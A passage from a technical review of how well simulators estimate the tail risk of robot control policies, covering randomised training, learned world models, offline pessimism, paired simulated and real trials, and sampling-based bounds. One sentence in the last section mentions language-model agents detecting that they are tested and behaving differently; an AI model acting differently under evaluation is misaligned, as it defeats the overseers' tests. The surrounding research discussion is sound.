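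This hardly matters for the trained hopper. Within a given model, its returns vary only with the starting conditions, and for the policy trained at 10%, the 10th percentile almost equals the mean. It would matter for the delivery robot, whose outcome in any model is mostly luck. An engineer could separate luck from differences between models by simulating many runs per model, but distinguishing a crash rate of 0.2% from one of 1% takes about a thousand runs, or 240,000 per iteration with 240 models.

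The formula is better for protecting the mean return against a wrong model. The code is better for estimating how bad the worst deliveries could be, because it also accounts for bad luck. The pooled CVaR of 88 can still be too optimistic, since the CVaR is 80 if the true crash rate is 1%.

### Unmodelled mass and adaptation

In another test, every training model had a torso mass of 6, and only friction, damping and joint inertia varied. The resulting policy still worked over a broad range of masses, but a narrower one than when mass had varied in training.

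This result is encouraging, because a real robot always differs from its simulator in ways that nobody randomised. A likely explanation is that a heavier torso affects the hopper's movements much as a change in joint inertia or friction does. If so, the result is little evidence about errors of a different kind, such as a broken joint, which training with varied friction does not prepare a policy for.

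Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested badly wrong initial beliefs by choosing a target hopper whose mass and friction were very unlikely under the training distribution. After each episode on the target, the algorithm computed how probable the observed movements were under many candidate values of mass and friction. It weighted the candidates accordingly, fitted a new distribution to them, and trained the policy again.

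Five episodes were enough for a return above 2,500, and 11 gave a good policy. Training from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. Adaptation is fast because each of the 1,000 steps in an episode provides information about mass and friction. It also helped that the target differed from the training models only in those two parameters, so the candidates included the correct model.

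Eleven episodes give much less information about a rare event. If a failure occurs in 1% of episodes, there is a 90% chance that none of the 11 will contain it, and the adapted ensemble could then give a wrong estimate of the tail with high confidence.

### Exponential criteria

A policy trained in a single simulator can also become more robust if its objective penalises bad runs. Noorani and colleagues, whose guarantee for entropic risk appeared above, trained policies to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and tested them on poles of length 0.2 to 0.8. They trained most of the policies for 2,000 episodes and reported results from ten independent training runs.

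The method keeps every run and gives it an exponential weight, whereas CVaR methods discard every run whose total reward is above a cutoff. With the risk parameter set to 0.1, an action followed by a total reward of 10 has about 55 times the weight of one followed by 50. The update makes both actions less likely, but the larger weight moves the policy away from the worse action much faster.

The ordinary policy did very well near the training length, but its CVaR at 10% fell quickly as the length changed. The risk-averse policies stayed stable over a wider range of lengths. They also did best on a double pendulum with a training length of 1.0 and test lengths from 0.7 to 1.3, although for one of the two algorithms the advantage held only for small changes in length.

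However, risk-seeking policies, which give extra weight to good runs, were also somewhat more robust than the ordinary ones, which the theory doesn't predict. Part of the benefit may therefore come from faster or more reliable learning, since the ordinary version of one algorithm needed 5,000 episodes to reach similar performance. This explanation is hard to rule out because Noorani and colleagues measured CVaR across ten training runs, so a single failed run could account for the entire worst 10%.

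### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the robot's next state. It can save engineers the work of writing a physics program, but it has no physical laws to constrain its predictions in situations the data don't cover. A policy trained inside it can drift into those situations because the network may wrongly predict high rewards there.

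*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines the Robotic World Model, a published simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh rebuilt the simulator, trained policies in it, and tested them in a separate MuJoCo model of the robot. The rebuilt simulator's training data were 200 seconds of simulated walking with no falls.

The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the rebuilt simulators, but in all 80 episodes in MuJoCo. If a fall is worth 0 and a completed walk 100, the CVaR at 5% is at least 96 in the rebuilt simulators and 0 in MuJoCo. This experiment also shows how far off the first simulator's estimate of the risk was, while most experiments of this kind only test how well a policy performs in the second simulator.

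The policies had moved far from the data, with imagined states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded ones as those of the original developers' walking policy. The simulators were also bad at predicting falls. When Singh gave them the true history shortly before a fall, they predicted it in no more than 12% of cases.

More data did not solve the problem. Singh trained new simulators on 6 million steps from MuJoCo, including noisy and random movements. One predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the developers' released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when the developers' walking policy ran inside it, the robot fell in 39% of episodes. With the same policy, the robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in MuJoCo and never in the released simulator. The more accurate simulator would therefore have greatly overestimated this policy's tail risk.

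Training a new policy in one of these simulators led to a different kind of exploitation. To keep the policy close to the data, the reward included a penalty whenever the simulator's five predictors disagreed. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately, and the average episode length fell from 228 steps to 1. Singh attributes part of the failure to two design mistakes, incorrect scaling of the states and too little training.

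### Checking a learned simulator

Short-term accuracy was a poor guide to which simulators were safe to train in. Singh took the released simulator, which had produced walking policies, and fine-tuned 18 copies of it on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them, including the three with the lowest eight-step error, produced policies that failed.

Running a trusted policy inside each simulator was a much better check. How well it followed commands there had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked in MuJoCo. But all 19 simulators descend from the same released model, so the check may only measure how far fine-tuning had moved each copy from that model. The check also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

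Singh also reports an error in measuring the tail. An early analysis treated 3,200 overlapping stretches of motion as independent, although they came from only four independent ones. The worst 5% of the sample contained 92.6% of the total prediction error, and all of that error came from two short pieces of recording that were sampled repeatedly. A CVaR computed from such a sample depends on only two events, even though it looks precise.

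### Pessimism in offline learning

In offline learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything out. The usual protection against exploitation is pessimism about actions that the data cover poorly. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2023) applies this pessimism to a learned simulator. *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) says that the method estimates risk under worst-case changes to the simulator's transitions, but that its guarantee requires those transitions to follow a normal distribution.

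That restriction is serious for rare disasters. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the delivery robot's real returns has a CVaR at 5% of 78.5, close to the true 80. Its CVaR at 1% is 72.5, but the true value is 0.

Yoo and Woo's own method doesn't need a simulator of the environment. They train several critics, networks that each predict the whole distribution of returns for an action. They take the lowest mean, the highest standard deviation, and the largest distance between any one critic's prediction and the combined prediction. They then value the action at the worst CVaR among all distributions that have that mean and standard deviation and lie within that distance of the most pessimistic critic's prediction.

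If the distance is large enough to have no effect, the worst CVaR is $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$, the lower end of the range given earlier for a return with known moments. With the delivery robot's simulated mean of 99.8 and standard deviation of 4.5, this gives 80.3 at the 5% level, very close to the real 80. A smaller distance gives a value between 80.3 and the simulated 96. The worst distribution then has the quantiles

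$$h(p)=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\lambda F^{-1}(p)-\phi(p)-a}{b}$$

where $F^{-1}$ is the predicted quantile function and $\phi(p)$ is $1/\alpha$ in the worst $\alpha$ fraction and 0 elsewhere. The constants $a$ and $b$ give the fraction a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda$ grows as the permitted distance shrinks. The paper prints the $\lambda$ term with the opposite sign. That can't be right, because a small distance would then turn the predicted distribution upside down.

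The method depends on the critics disagreeing where they are wrong. If the recorded data contain car-park deliveries but no crashes, every critic may predict a return of 100 with certainty. The standard deviation and the distance are then both zero, so the method gives no protection.

Singh's audit suggests that even when there is disagreement, it can be much too small. In the Robotic World Model, disagreement between the five predictors ranked errors by size well. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a correct normal estimate. If the errors were normal, the predicted standard deviation was about 17 times too small. Those predictors forecast states and shared most of their network, so Yoo and Woo's critics may do better.

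In tests on finance and self-driving, Yoo and Woo report 11.2% to 18.5% less risk than the best earlier method. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where zero is on the reward scale. For example, reducing the average loss in the worst runs from 20 to 17 is a 15% improvement, but if a fixed loss of 80 were added to every run, the same reduction would be a 3% improvement.

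### Training the simulator against an adversary

An engineer can try to remove the errors that a policy would exploit, rather than make the policy more cautious. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) does this with an algorithm called WAKER, which collects more data in environments where it estimates that the learned model has the largest errors, whereas plain domain randomisation draws training environments uniformly. The resulting policies were more robust than those from several other methods, including in environments outside the training range.

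The theory behind WAKER bounds how much a policy that is optimal in the model can lose in the real environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,e$$

where $e$ is the average total variation error along the path of an exploration policy that seeks out the largest errors. At $\gamma$ = 0.99 the factor is 39,600, and no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if $e$ is below about 0.25%.

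Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, turn the idea into a game. One player chooses a simulator $\hat M$, and an adversary chooses the policy whose value in $\hat M$ differs most from its value $V_\pi(M)$ in the real environment:

$$\min_{\hat M}\max_\pi\big|V_\pi(M)-V_\pi(\hat M)\big|$$

For the delivery robot, the adversary would choose the car park, where the simulated mean is 3 points too high, over the old route, where it is 0.8 points too high. Training for average accuracy might never correct the error in the car park if few recorded runs go there.

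Dann and colleagues define an "Error-MDP" to find the adversary's policy. It has the real environment's states and transitions, but the reward at each step is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states. An ordinary learning algorithm can then search for the policy that accumulates the most error. They prove that the largest gap in value is at most $\gamma L_v$ times the highest return in the Error-MDP, where $L_v$ limits how fast values can change from one state to the next.

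The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call the result a duality. The bound can be loose, as in their example of a television showing static in the background. They argue that a good simulator should ignore the static because it is impossible to predict and irrelevant to the task. But a simulator that ignores it has a large error whenever the television is in view. The adversary in the Error-MDP would therefore seek out the television, even though this error has no bearing on the value of any policy.

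They report that the method reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and that policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real performance. The experiments used a controlled two-dimensional scenario in which the "real" environment was another simulation. This makes the adversary easy to run, whereas outside a simulator it would have to send a real robot wherever the model is worst. A 95% chance of seeing at least one crash in the car park would require about 100 deliveries, of which three would crash on average.

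The game also concerns the mean, and a simulator with the right mean for every policy can still be wrong about CVaR. In principle, the same approach could cover the tail. For a fixed cutoff $s$, the expected shortfall below $s$ is an ordinary value if the state includes the reward collected so far. An adversary could choose both the policy and $s$ to find the largest error in the expected shortfall. Dividing that error by $\alpha$ would bound the error in CVaR.

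### Mismatches that nobody thought of

Most of these experiments can't test for errors that nobody thought of, because the people who built the training simulator also chose how the second simulator would differ from it. They changed masses, friction or pole lengths because they already knew that these might be wrong. An experimenter who had thought of the reversing cars in the car park could have put them in the training simulator.

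Using the same physics engine for the simulator and the stand-in for reality hides further errors. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained and tested in MuJoCo, so if MuJoCo models the contact between foot and ground badly, the same mistake is in both environments and doesn't affect the results. Singh's test is stronger in this respect because the released simulator learned from its developers' data and Singh built the MuJoCo model separately. However, the robot trots on flat ground in both.

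*Physical AI* (2026) separates errors in the dynamics, such as wrong friction, from two problems that are easier to miss. Training may not cover the starting states, objects and tasks that the robot will meet, and success in the simulator may not be success in reality, as when a robot pushes a part to the right depth but the part wouldn't stay in place. Changing a mass or a pole length tests only for errors in the dynamics. Singh ran into the problem of defining success when two of nine simulators produced policies that stood still. These policies never fell, so their returns ranked third and fourth, and Singh had to introduce a new score that measured walking.

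Testing at chosen parameter values also doesn't show how likely those values are. In the hopper experiment, the 10th percentile describes the worst tenth of a grid. An evenly spaced grid puts half of its masses more than 1.5 away from the average of 6, while the training distribution puts only 28% that far away. Neither figure measures how often a real hopper would have such a mass, so a failure rate of 5% to 10% in the tests is not an estimate of the failure rate in real runs.

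## Experiments that pair simulated runs with real robot trials

Trials on a real robot can reveal simulator errors that nobody thought to look for, but they are slow, and most manipulation studies report only 20 to 40 of them. In a paired design, the experimenter recreates each real trial in the simulator, with the same policy, object and starting position. The difference between the two outcomes measures the simulator's error for that trial, and the average difference can correct the estimate from a much larger set of simulated runs. Unlike reweighting by transition ratios, this doesn't require estimating how the simulator's transition probabilities differ from the real ones.

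### Correlation across policies

Earlier researchers, including Kadian and colleagues in 2020, asked the simpler question of whether policies that do well in simulation also do well on hardware. SIMPLER, a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 2024, adjusts images and physical parameters to resemble the real setup more closely, and its rankings of robot policies match real-world rankings. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) cite these and several other studies as growing evidence that simulated and real performance correlate well in aggregate. Some of the newer studies replace the physics simulator with a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will see.

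A high correlation between simulated and real results across policies is weak evidence that the simulator estimates tail risk accurately, because the correlation can be high even when the errors are large. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes with simulated crash rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, and the real rates are five times as high. The simulated and real rates are perfectly correlated, but the simulated CVaRs at 5% are 98, 96 and 94, while the real ones are 90, 80 and 70.

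Correcting a simulated estimate requires simulated and real outcomes to be correlated across individual trials of the same policy. Correlation across policies is not enough, because a simulator can rank policies correctly without predicting which trials will fail.

### Prediction-powered inference

Badithela and colleagues base their method, SureSim, on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few accurate measurements. Let $Y_i$ be the real score of trial $i$ and $\tilde Y_i$ the simulated score of the same trial. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further simulated runs, the simplest version of the estimate is

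$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde Y_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-\tilde Y_i)$$

Suppose the delivery robot averages 99.8 over many simulated runs. In 100 paired deliveries, it averages 99 in reality and 100 in simulation. The correction is −1, so the estimate is 98.8. Any systematic simulator error shifts both simulated averages equally, so it cancels and the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is.

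A bad simulator does make the estimate noisier. If the real scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the simulated ones $\tilde\sigma$, and the correlation within pairs is $\rho$, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2+\tilde\sigma^2-2\rho\sigma\tilde\sigma}{n}+\frac{\tilde\sigma^2}{N}$$

More simulation reduces only the last term. With equal standard deviations, a correlation of 0.8 and unlimited simulation, the variance is $0.4\sigma^2/n$, so 100 pairs are as good as 250 real trials. Multiplying every simulated score by a well-chosen weight, here 0.8, reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2/n$, which makes 100 pairs as good as 278 real trials.

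The weight matters more when the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.3, the unweighted estimate makes 100 pairs worth 71 real trials, because the simulator adds more noise than it removes, while the best weight makes them worth 110. With equal standard deviations, the unweighted estimate helps only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. SureSim uses the unweighted estimate. Badithela and colleagues also tried another method that estimates the best adjustment from the data, but its confidence intervals appeared to contain the true mean less often as the number of simulated runs grew.

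SureSim computes its own intervals using a betting argument by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For each candidate value of the mean, a hypothetical gambler bets, trial by trial, that the next score will be above or below it, at odds that are fair if the candidate is correct. In that case, the gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by ten. A 90% confidence interval therefore excludes every candidate against which the gambler would have won that much. This works at any sample size and for any distribution of scores in a known range.

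### SureSim on a robot arm

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by removing noise from random ones. It had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The other was $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ranged from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

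To help the two halves of each pair agree, both used the same random seed, and the simulated score was an average over 20 slightly different starting positions around the real one. The table gives the results, along with those of a test in which a second simulator replaced the real robot. The last column shows the number of real trials that one pair would replace in large samples with unlimited simulation.

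| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Worth of one pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 1.9 |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 1.5 |
| $\pi_0$, three starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.5 |
| $\pi_0$, second simulator as reality | 0.97 | 0.116 | 0.006 | 19 |

The actual savings in real trials were smaller. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations of the diffusion policy, the average 90% interval was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The 60 pairs were therefore as informative as about 80 real trials, a saving of just over 25%, rather than the 116 implied by the table. For $\pi_0$ with four starting positions, the saving was just over 20%. Much of the shortfall arises because the interval is valid at any sample size. The 60 trials of the diffusion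 policy also took more hardware time than 60 single runs would, because each trial averaged five real runs.

The simulator did not help for $\pi_0$ when only three of the four starting positions were included. Leaving out the fourth, which was harder both in simulation and in reality, reduced the correlation from 0.59 to about zero. The simulated results apparently reflected the difficulty of that position but did not predict which objects the arm would drop from the other three. A simulator's usefulness therefore depends on the set of trials as well as on its physics.

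The hardware tests didn't fully satisfy the conditions of SureSim's guarantee. The proof assumes that the paired and additional trials come from the same distribution, with the real ones chosen at random. But the additional objects came from an online library, because no collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models exists. With four starting positions, $\pi_0$ scored 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects and 0.772 on the library. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.777, although the average real score was 0.825. The estimate is almost 0.05 too low for the policy's performance on the 120 real objects, and those objects aren't a random sample that would support an estimate for objects in general.

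### Pairing and rare crashes

SureSim bounds the mean, but the same correction can be applied to CVaR. For a fixed cutoff $s$, the expected shortfall below $s$ is also a mean. An engineer can estimate it from the simulated shortfalls plus the average paired difference and put the result into the maximisation formula:

$$\max_s\Big\{s-\frac1\alpha\Big[\frac1N\sum_{j}(s-\tilde Y_j)^++\frac1n\sum_{i}\big((s-Y_i)^+-(s-\tilde Y_i)^+\big)\Big]\Big\}$$

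Badithela and colleagues don't attempt this, and rare crashes would make it difficult. If the robot crashes in 1% of real runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 paired trials contain no real crash. The simulated runs usually contain none either, so every difference is zero and the corrected CVaR at 5% stays at the simulator's estimate of 96, when the true value is 80. One real crash in the 100 pairs lowers the estimate to 76, and two lower it to 56. If one simulated run crashes and no real run does, the estimate rises to 116, which is higher than the best possible return.

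Better pairing can't improve the estimate much. In the best case, every simulated crash is paired with a real one, but the correlation is still only 0.45 because the simulator misses four real crashes in five. At that correlation, 100 pairs give the same precision as 125 real trials. Estimating the CVaR at 5% to within a standard error of 5 points would take about 1,270 pairs, compared with 1,580 real runs without a simulator. If crashes are mostly due to chance, so that a simulated crash doesn't help predict the outcome of the real run with the same start, 100 pairs give only as much precision as 83 real trials.

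SureSim's least successful test resembles tail-risk estimation because failures were rare. With three starting positions, $\pi_0$ had an average real score of 0.983, and its failures in simulation didn't predict the real ones. Pairing simulated and real trials works best where failures are common and depend on something visible at the start, such as an object's shape.

Some choices that help estimate the mean would also have to change for CVaR. Averaging 20 simulated runs hides a single crash, so the engineer would have to compute the shortfall of each run before averaging. Badithela and colleagues also adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This is a reasonable way to remove a visual mismatch, but it can also remove simulated failures that have real counterparts.

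One suggestion is to choose real trials where the simulator is likely to be most wrong, instead of at random. For the delivery robot, that could mean starting trials in the busy street, where one in ten ends in a crash. The engineer would still need to know how often ordinary deliveries use that street.

### Adding the measured gap to the simulator

Comparing single steps gives far more data per hour of hardware time than comparing whole runs. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, use such comparisons to make the simulator more cautious. Their procedure works as follows:

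1. Put the real robot in a random state, give it a random command, and record where it is one step later.
2. Compute the distance between that state and the one the simulator predicts.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and keep the largest distance, $\Lambda$.
4. Add a random disturbance of size up to $\Lambda$ to every step of the simulator, and test the policy there.

If Λ is the largest distance among the N steps, then with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all steps have a discrepancy above Λ. For example, 299 steps give 95% confidence that at least 99% of all steps have a discrepancy no larger than Λ, by the same calculation that gave 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a crash.

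Akella and colleagues applied the method to small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech, and to a four-legged robot. Both simulators modeled the robot as a "unicycle", a point that moves forward and turns exactly as commanded. For the Robotarium, they used 600 real steps, enough to find a bound that covers 99.5% of discrepancies between simulator and robot with 95% confidence, and the bound held in a larger sample of 2,400. For the four-legged robot, they used 100 steps, enough to cover 97% with the same confidence.

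They then tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot in the disturbed simulator, until they found a set that passed 300 random scenarios. By the same argument, that set should succeed in at least 99% of simulated scenarios, with 95% confidence. Trying many sets weakens this claim because each unsafe set could pass by luck, but a further 20,000 simulated scenarios supported the result. On hardware, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 random tests in the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot.

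These tests can't confirm a 99% success rate. Forty successes with no failures rule out a failure rate above 7.2% with 95% confidence, and ten rule out only rates above 26%. Both bounds are above 5%, so if a failure is worth 0, the CVaR at the 5% level could still be 0 in either case.

The theory covers only one step at a time, so it doesn't fill the gap. If a scenario lasted 200 steps and each discrepancy independently had a 99.5% chance of staying within $\Lambda$, all 200 would stay within it in only 37% of runs. To guarantee that 99% of runs stay within the bound throughout, without assuming independence, would take about 60,000 real steps.

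Another weakness is that Akella and colleagues draw a new random disturbance at every step, so the errors partly cancel, while a real robot with a bent wheel drifts the same way every time. Over 100 steps, a constant drift of 1 centimetre per step moves the robot 1 metre off course, while random sideways errors of up to 1 centimetre per step typically move it about 6 centimetres. The disturbed simulator could in principle produce the real path, but 300 runs would almost certainly not include it. An engineer could deal with this by letting an adversary choose the disturbance, as in robust planning. That would still leave out hazards missing from the simulator, such as cars reversing in the car park, because the disturbance changes only the robot's own position.

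### A CVaR bound from the worst run

Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, extend the worst-of-$N$ idea from a success rate to CVaR and related measures. Their method needs a known worst possible return $b$. If the lowest return in $N$ runs is $\zeta$, then with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$ at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all runs return less than $\zeta$. Assuming that all of those return $b$, and that every other run returns exactly $\zeta$, gives a lower bound. They state it as an optimisation problem, but for CVaR and $\epsilon<\alpha$ it has a simple solution:

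$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ \ge\ \zeta-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}(\zeta-b)$$

They prove the bound for a cutoff fixed in advance, then choose the best cutoff using the same sample. This isn't valid in general, but it is for CVaR because the single statement about $\zeta$ covers every cutoff at once.

After 299 deliveries without a crash, the lower bound on the CVaR at 5% is 80. But a single crash reduces both $\zeta$ and the bound to 0, because the method uses only the worst run. Counting the crashes gives a much better bound here. One crash in 299 runs is compatible with a crash rate of at most about 1.6%, which gives a CVaR of at least 68. The worst-run bound is more useful when returns vary continuously and the worst run is not a disaster.

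The bound holds for whichever system produced the runs. Akella and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated team of three robots that must reach their goals without colliding. When the runs are simulated, the bound corrects for a small sample but not for errors in the simulator. Computing it from hardware runs requires no simulator but takes hundreds of trials.

### Simulation-gap functions

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) describe the gap with a function of the state and the command, because a single number would treat easy and difficult manoeuvres alike. They run a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator from a grid of states and fit the smallest function of a chosen form that exceeds the observed differences. They then add margins for sampling error and for the states between grid points.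 A controller designed for the simple model must tolerate any error up to the function's value.

Earlier work by the same group treated the detailed simulator as deterministic. When the simulator included random noise, a TurtleBot (a small wheeled robot) with a controller designed this way collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. With the new function, there were no collisions in 1,000 runs. If a collision scores 0 and a safe run scores 100, the CVaR at 5% rose from about 12 to at least 94.

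Part of this improvement may come from a wide margin. The robot can move at most 1 centimetre in one step of the model, but the function allows an error of about 11 centimetres in each position coordinate. The paper's formula, with its reported constants, would give an allowance of about 2 centimetres.

The guarantee is also narrower than the result, because it limits only the error in the average next state. A robot that swerves a metre to the left half the time and a metre to the right otherwise has an average error of zero. The probability calculation also covers only one state and command at a time, while a run passes through many. Sangeerth and colleagues therefore claim only that the expected path meets the specification, and they leave the actual path to future work.

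Sangeerth and colleagues have not yet run experiments on a real robot. They use a detailed simulator in its place, assuming it is close to reality, and plan to measure the gap between the simulator and reality later with real data.

### A risk-averse walking robot

Besides helping to measure or bound the simulator's error, hardware trials can test whether a policy trained to be cautious in simulation copes better with the real world. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) tested this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog.

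Zeng and Dixit trained policies on simulated flat ground to maximise the mean return, subject to the constraint that the CVaR stay above a threshold $\beta$. Keeping the mean as the objective lets the policy continue to learn from its good runs. Each update during training moves the threshold 30% of the way towards the current VaR. Since VaR is never below CVaR, the policy can hardly ever satisfy the constraint once its returns settle, and the constraint acts as a permanent penalty on bad runs. Zeng and Dixit cite earlier work that gives guarantees in altered environments, but those guarantees require such a constraint to hold, so they don't apply if the policy never satisfies it.

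The real-robot trials compared policies trained at $\alpha$ = 5% and 25% with one trained by PPO, a standard method that maximises the mean. The ramp and the "grass" (artificial turf with soft cones hidden under it) were new to all three policies. Each cell gives the success rate and the reward per second.

| Terrain | $\alpha$ = 5% | $\alpha$ = 25% | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat ground | 100%, 1.05 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.35 |
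| Ramp | 55%, 0.95 | 70%, 1.32 | 30%, 1.18 |
| Grass | 85%, 1.01 | 60%, 1.14 | 55%, 1.09 |

Both cautious policies succeeded more often than PPO on the unfamiliar terrains, and at $\alpha$ = 25% performance on flat ground was only slightly worse. The most cautious policy was not always the safest, since on the ramp it took short steps and sometimes failed to climb at all.

There are too few trials to detect small differences between policies. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials per policy and terrain, but 15 trials cannot produce rates such as 70% and 30%, while 20 could produce every rate in the table. Even with 20 trials, two equally good policies would show a difference as large as 85% against 55% about 8% of the time. The difference between 70% and 30% on the ramp is more convincing, because equally good policies would show one that large only about 3% of the time.

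The experiment also doesn't strictly measure tail risk. Failure rates on the two difficult terrains ranged from 15% to 70%, so if a failure is worth 0, every policy there has a CVaR of 0 at the 5% level. The experiment supports the weaker claim that training on the bad tail in simulation can make a robot steadier on unfamiliar ground.

### Choosing the level of caution during operation

No policy was best everywhere, so Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among the three as it walked. Like RA-UCB, the selection rule uses an exploration bonus. It adds the bonus to each policy's average reward so far, and the robot uses the policy with the highest total. In seven trials on each terrain, the robot settled on a policy within about two minutes, choosing PPO on flat ground and the 25% policy on the ramp.

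On grass, the robot made a worse choice. It stopped using the 5% policy, which had the lowest reward per second but succeeded in 85% of trials, and divided its time almost equally between the other two. At their measured success rates, that mixture would succeed about 58% of the time. The selection rule maximises mean reward, so the caution from training is lost when the robot chooses a policy. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge this and leave a risk measure for the selection step as an open problem. Comparing the policies' tails within two minutes would be hard, because the robot would first have to fall repeatedly.

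*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that starts out cautious and gradually becomes less so. The agent predicts the whole distribution of future costs, such as the penalty for entering a dangerous area, and uses an encoder network to infer from recent observations what kind of environment it is in. At first it judges each action by the worst part of the predicted cost distribution. As the encoder's estimate becomes more reliable, the agent considers more of the distribution and moves towards using the mean.

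In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the agent had an average cost of 8.9 in new environments, compared with 35.9 for domain randomisation and 29.6 for training in a single environment. Its reward was also lower, at 50 compared with 83 and 91 respectively. In a driving task with a limit of 20, its cost was 16.8, while the four other methods all exceeded 18. These environments were simulated, although the paper describes the test as deployment.

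The limit applies to the expected cost, so the tail is only a safety margin for the mean. Han and Feng also assume that the real environment lies within the range of the training environments, and they use simulations to decide how quickly to relax. This may work for friction but is riskier for rare events, as with EPOpt's adaptation.

### Learning on the real vehicle

An agent that learns on the real robot has no simulator error to correct. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, used this approach to train a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground. Several networks each predict the distribution of returns for an action, and the car chooses actions by the CVaR of the pooled distribution. The system also limits the car's actions strictly at first, and relaxes the limits only when the networks predict with high confidence that actions near them are safe.

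Pooling makes disagreement between the networks count as risk, because the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the average of the separate CVaRs. How much lower it is depends on $\alpha$. With predicted crash rates of 0.2% and 1%, as in the earlier Bayesian example, the pooled CVaR at the 5% level equals the average of the separate ones. At the 0.5% level, the separate values are 60 and 0, which average 30, but the pooled value is 0. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a crash, disagreement lowers the pooled CVaR below the average only when at least one network predicts a crash rate above $\alpha$.

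Stachowicz and Levine report that the car ended up more than 10% faster, with less than half as many failures during training and almost none at high speed. But it still had to crash to learn about crashes. After a crash, a tenth-scale car needs some repairs and someone to put it back on its wheels, but with a full-size car, the crashes would be the disasters that the tail estimate is supposed to prevent.

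## Records from deployed systems: driving, bank trading and language-model agents

Checking a forecast about one run in a thousand takes more than a few dozen hardware trials. The daily operations of a fleet or a bank can provide enough data, if someone recorded the forecast beforehand. Banks have recorded such forecasts since the 1990s. Self-driving cars have both simulated and real crash rates, but the two sets of rates come from different cars. Language-model agents add another problem, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

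### Simulating rare crashes

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimate how often a self-driving car gets into danger in ordinary traffic. The random conditions $X$ of a run are the starting positions, speeds and driving styles of the other cars, and $P_0$ is their distribution in normal traffic. The measure of safety $f(X)$ is the shortest time to collision during the run, meaning how soon the car would have hit another if neither had changed speed or course. They want the probability that this time falls to some small threshold $\gamma$ or below:

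$$p_\gamma=P_0\big(f(X)\le\gamma\big)$$

Plain simulation takes about $1/(p_\gamma\varepsilon^2)$ runs to estimate a probability $p_\gamma$ with a relative error of $\varepsilon$. If $p_\gamma$ is one in 100,000, getting within 10% takes about ten million runs.

O'Kelly and colleagues reduce the number of simulated runs needed by using the cross-entropy method, the reweighted sampling that CeSoR later used for training. Each round simulates up to 5,000 runs and shifts the sampling towards the most dangerous 1%. In a test with five other cars on two kilometres of a Californian highway, the sampling shifted towards runs in which the other cars boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove 20% faster. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation. They also claim that their method is faster than road testing by a factor of 10 to 300 times the number of processors,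 but much of that comes from the simulator, which runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor.

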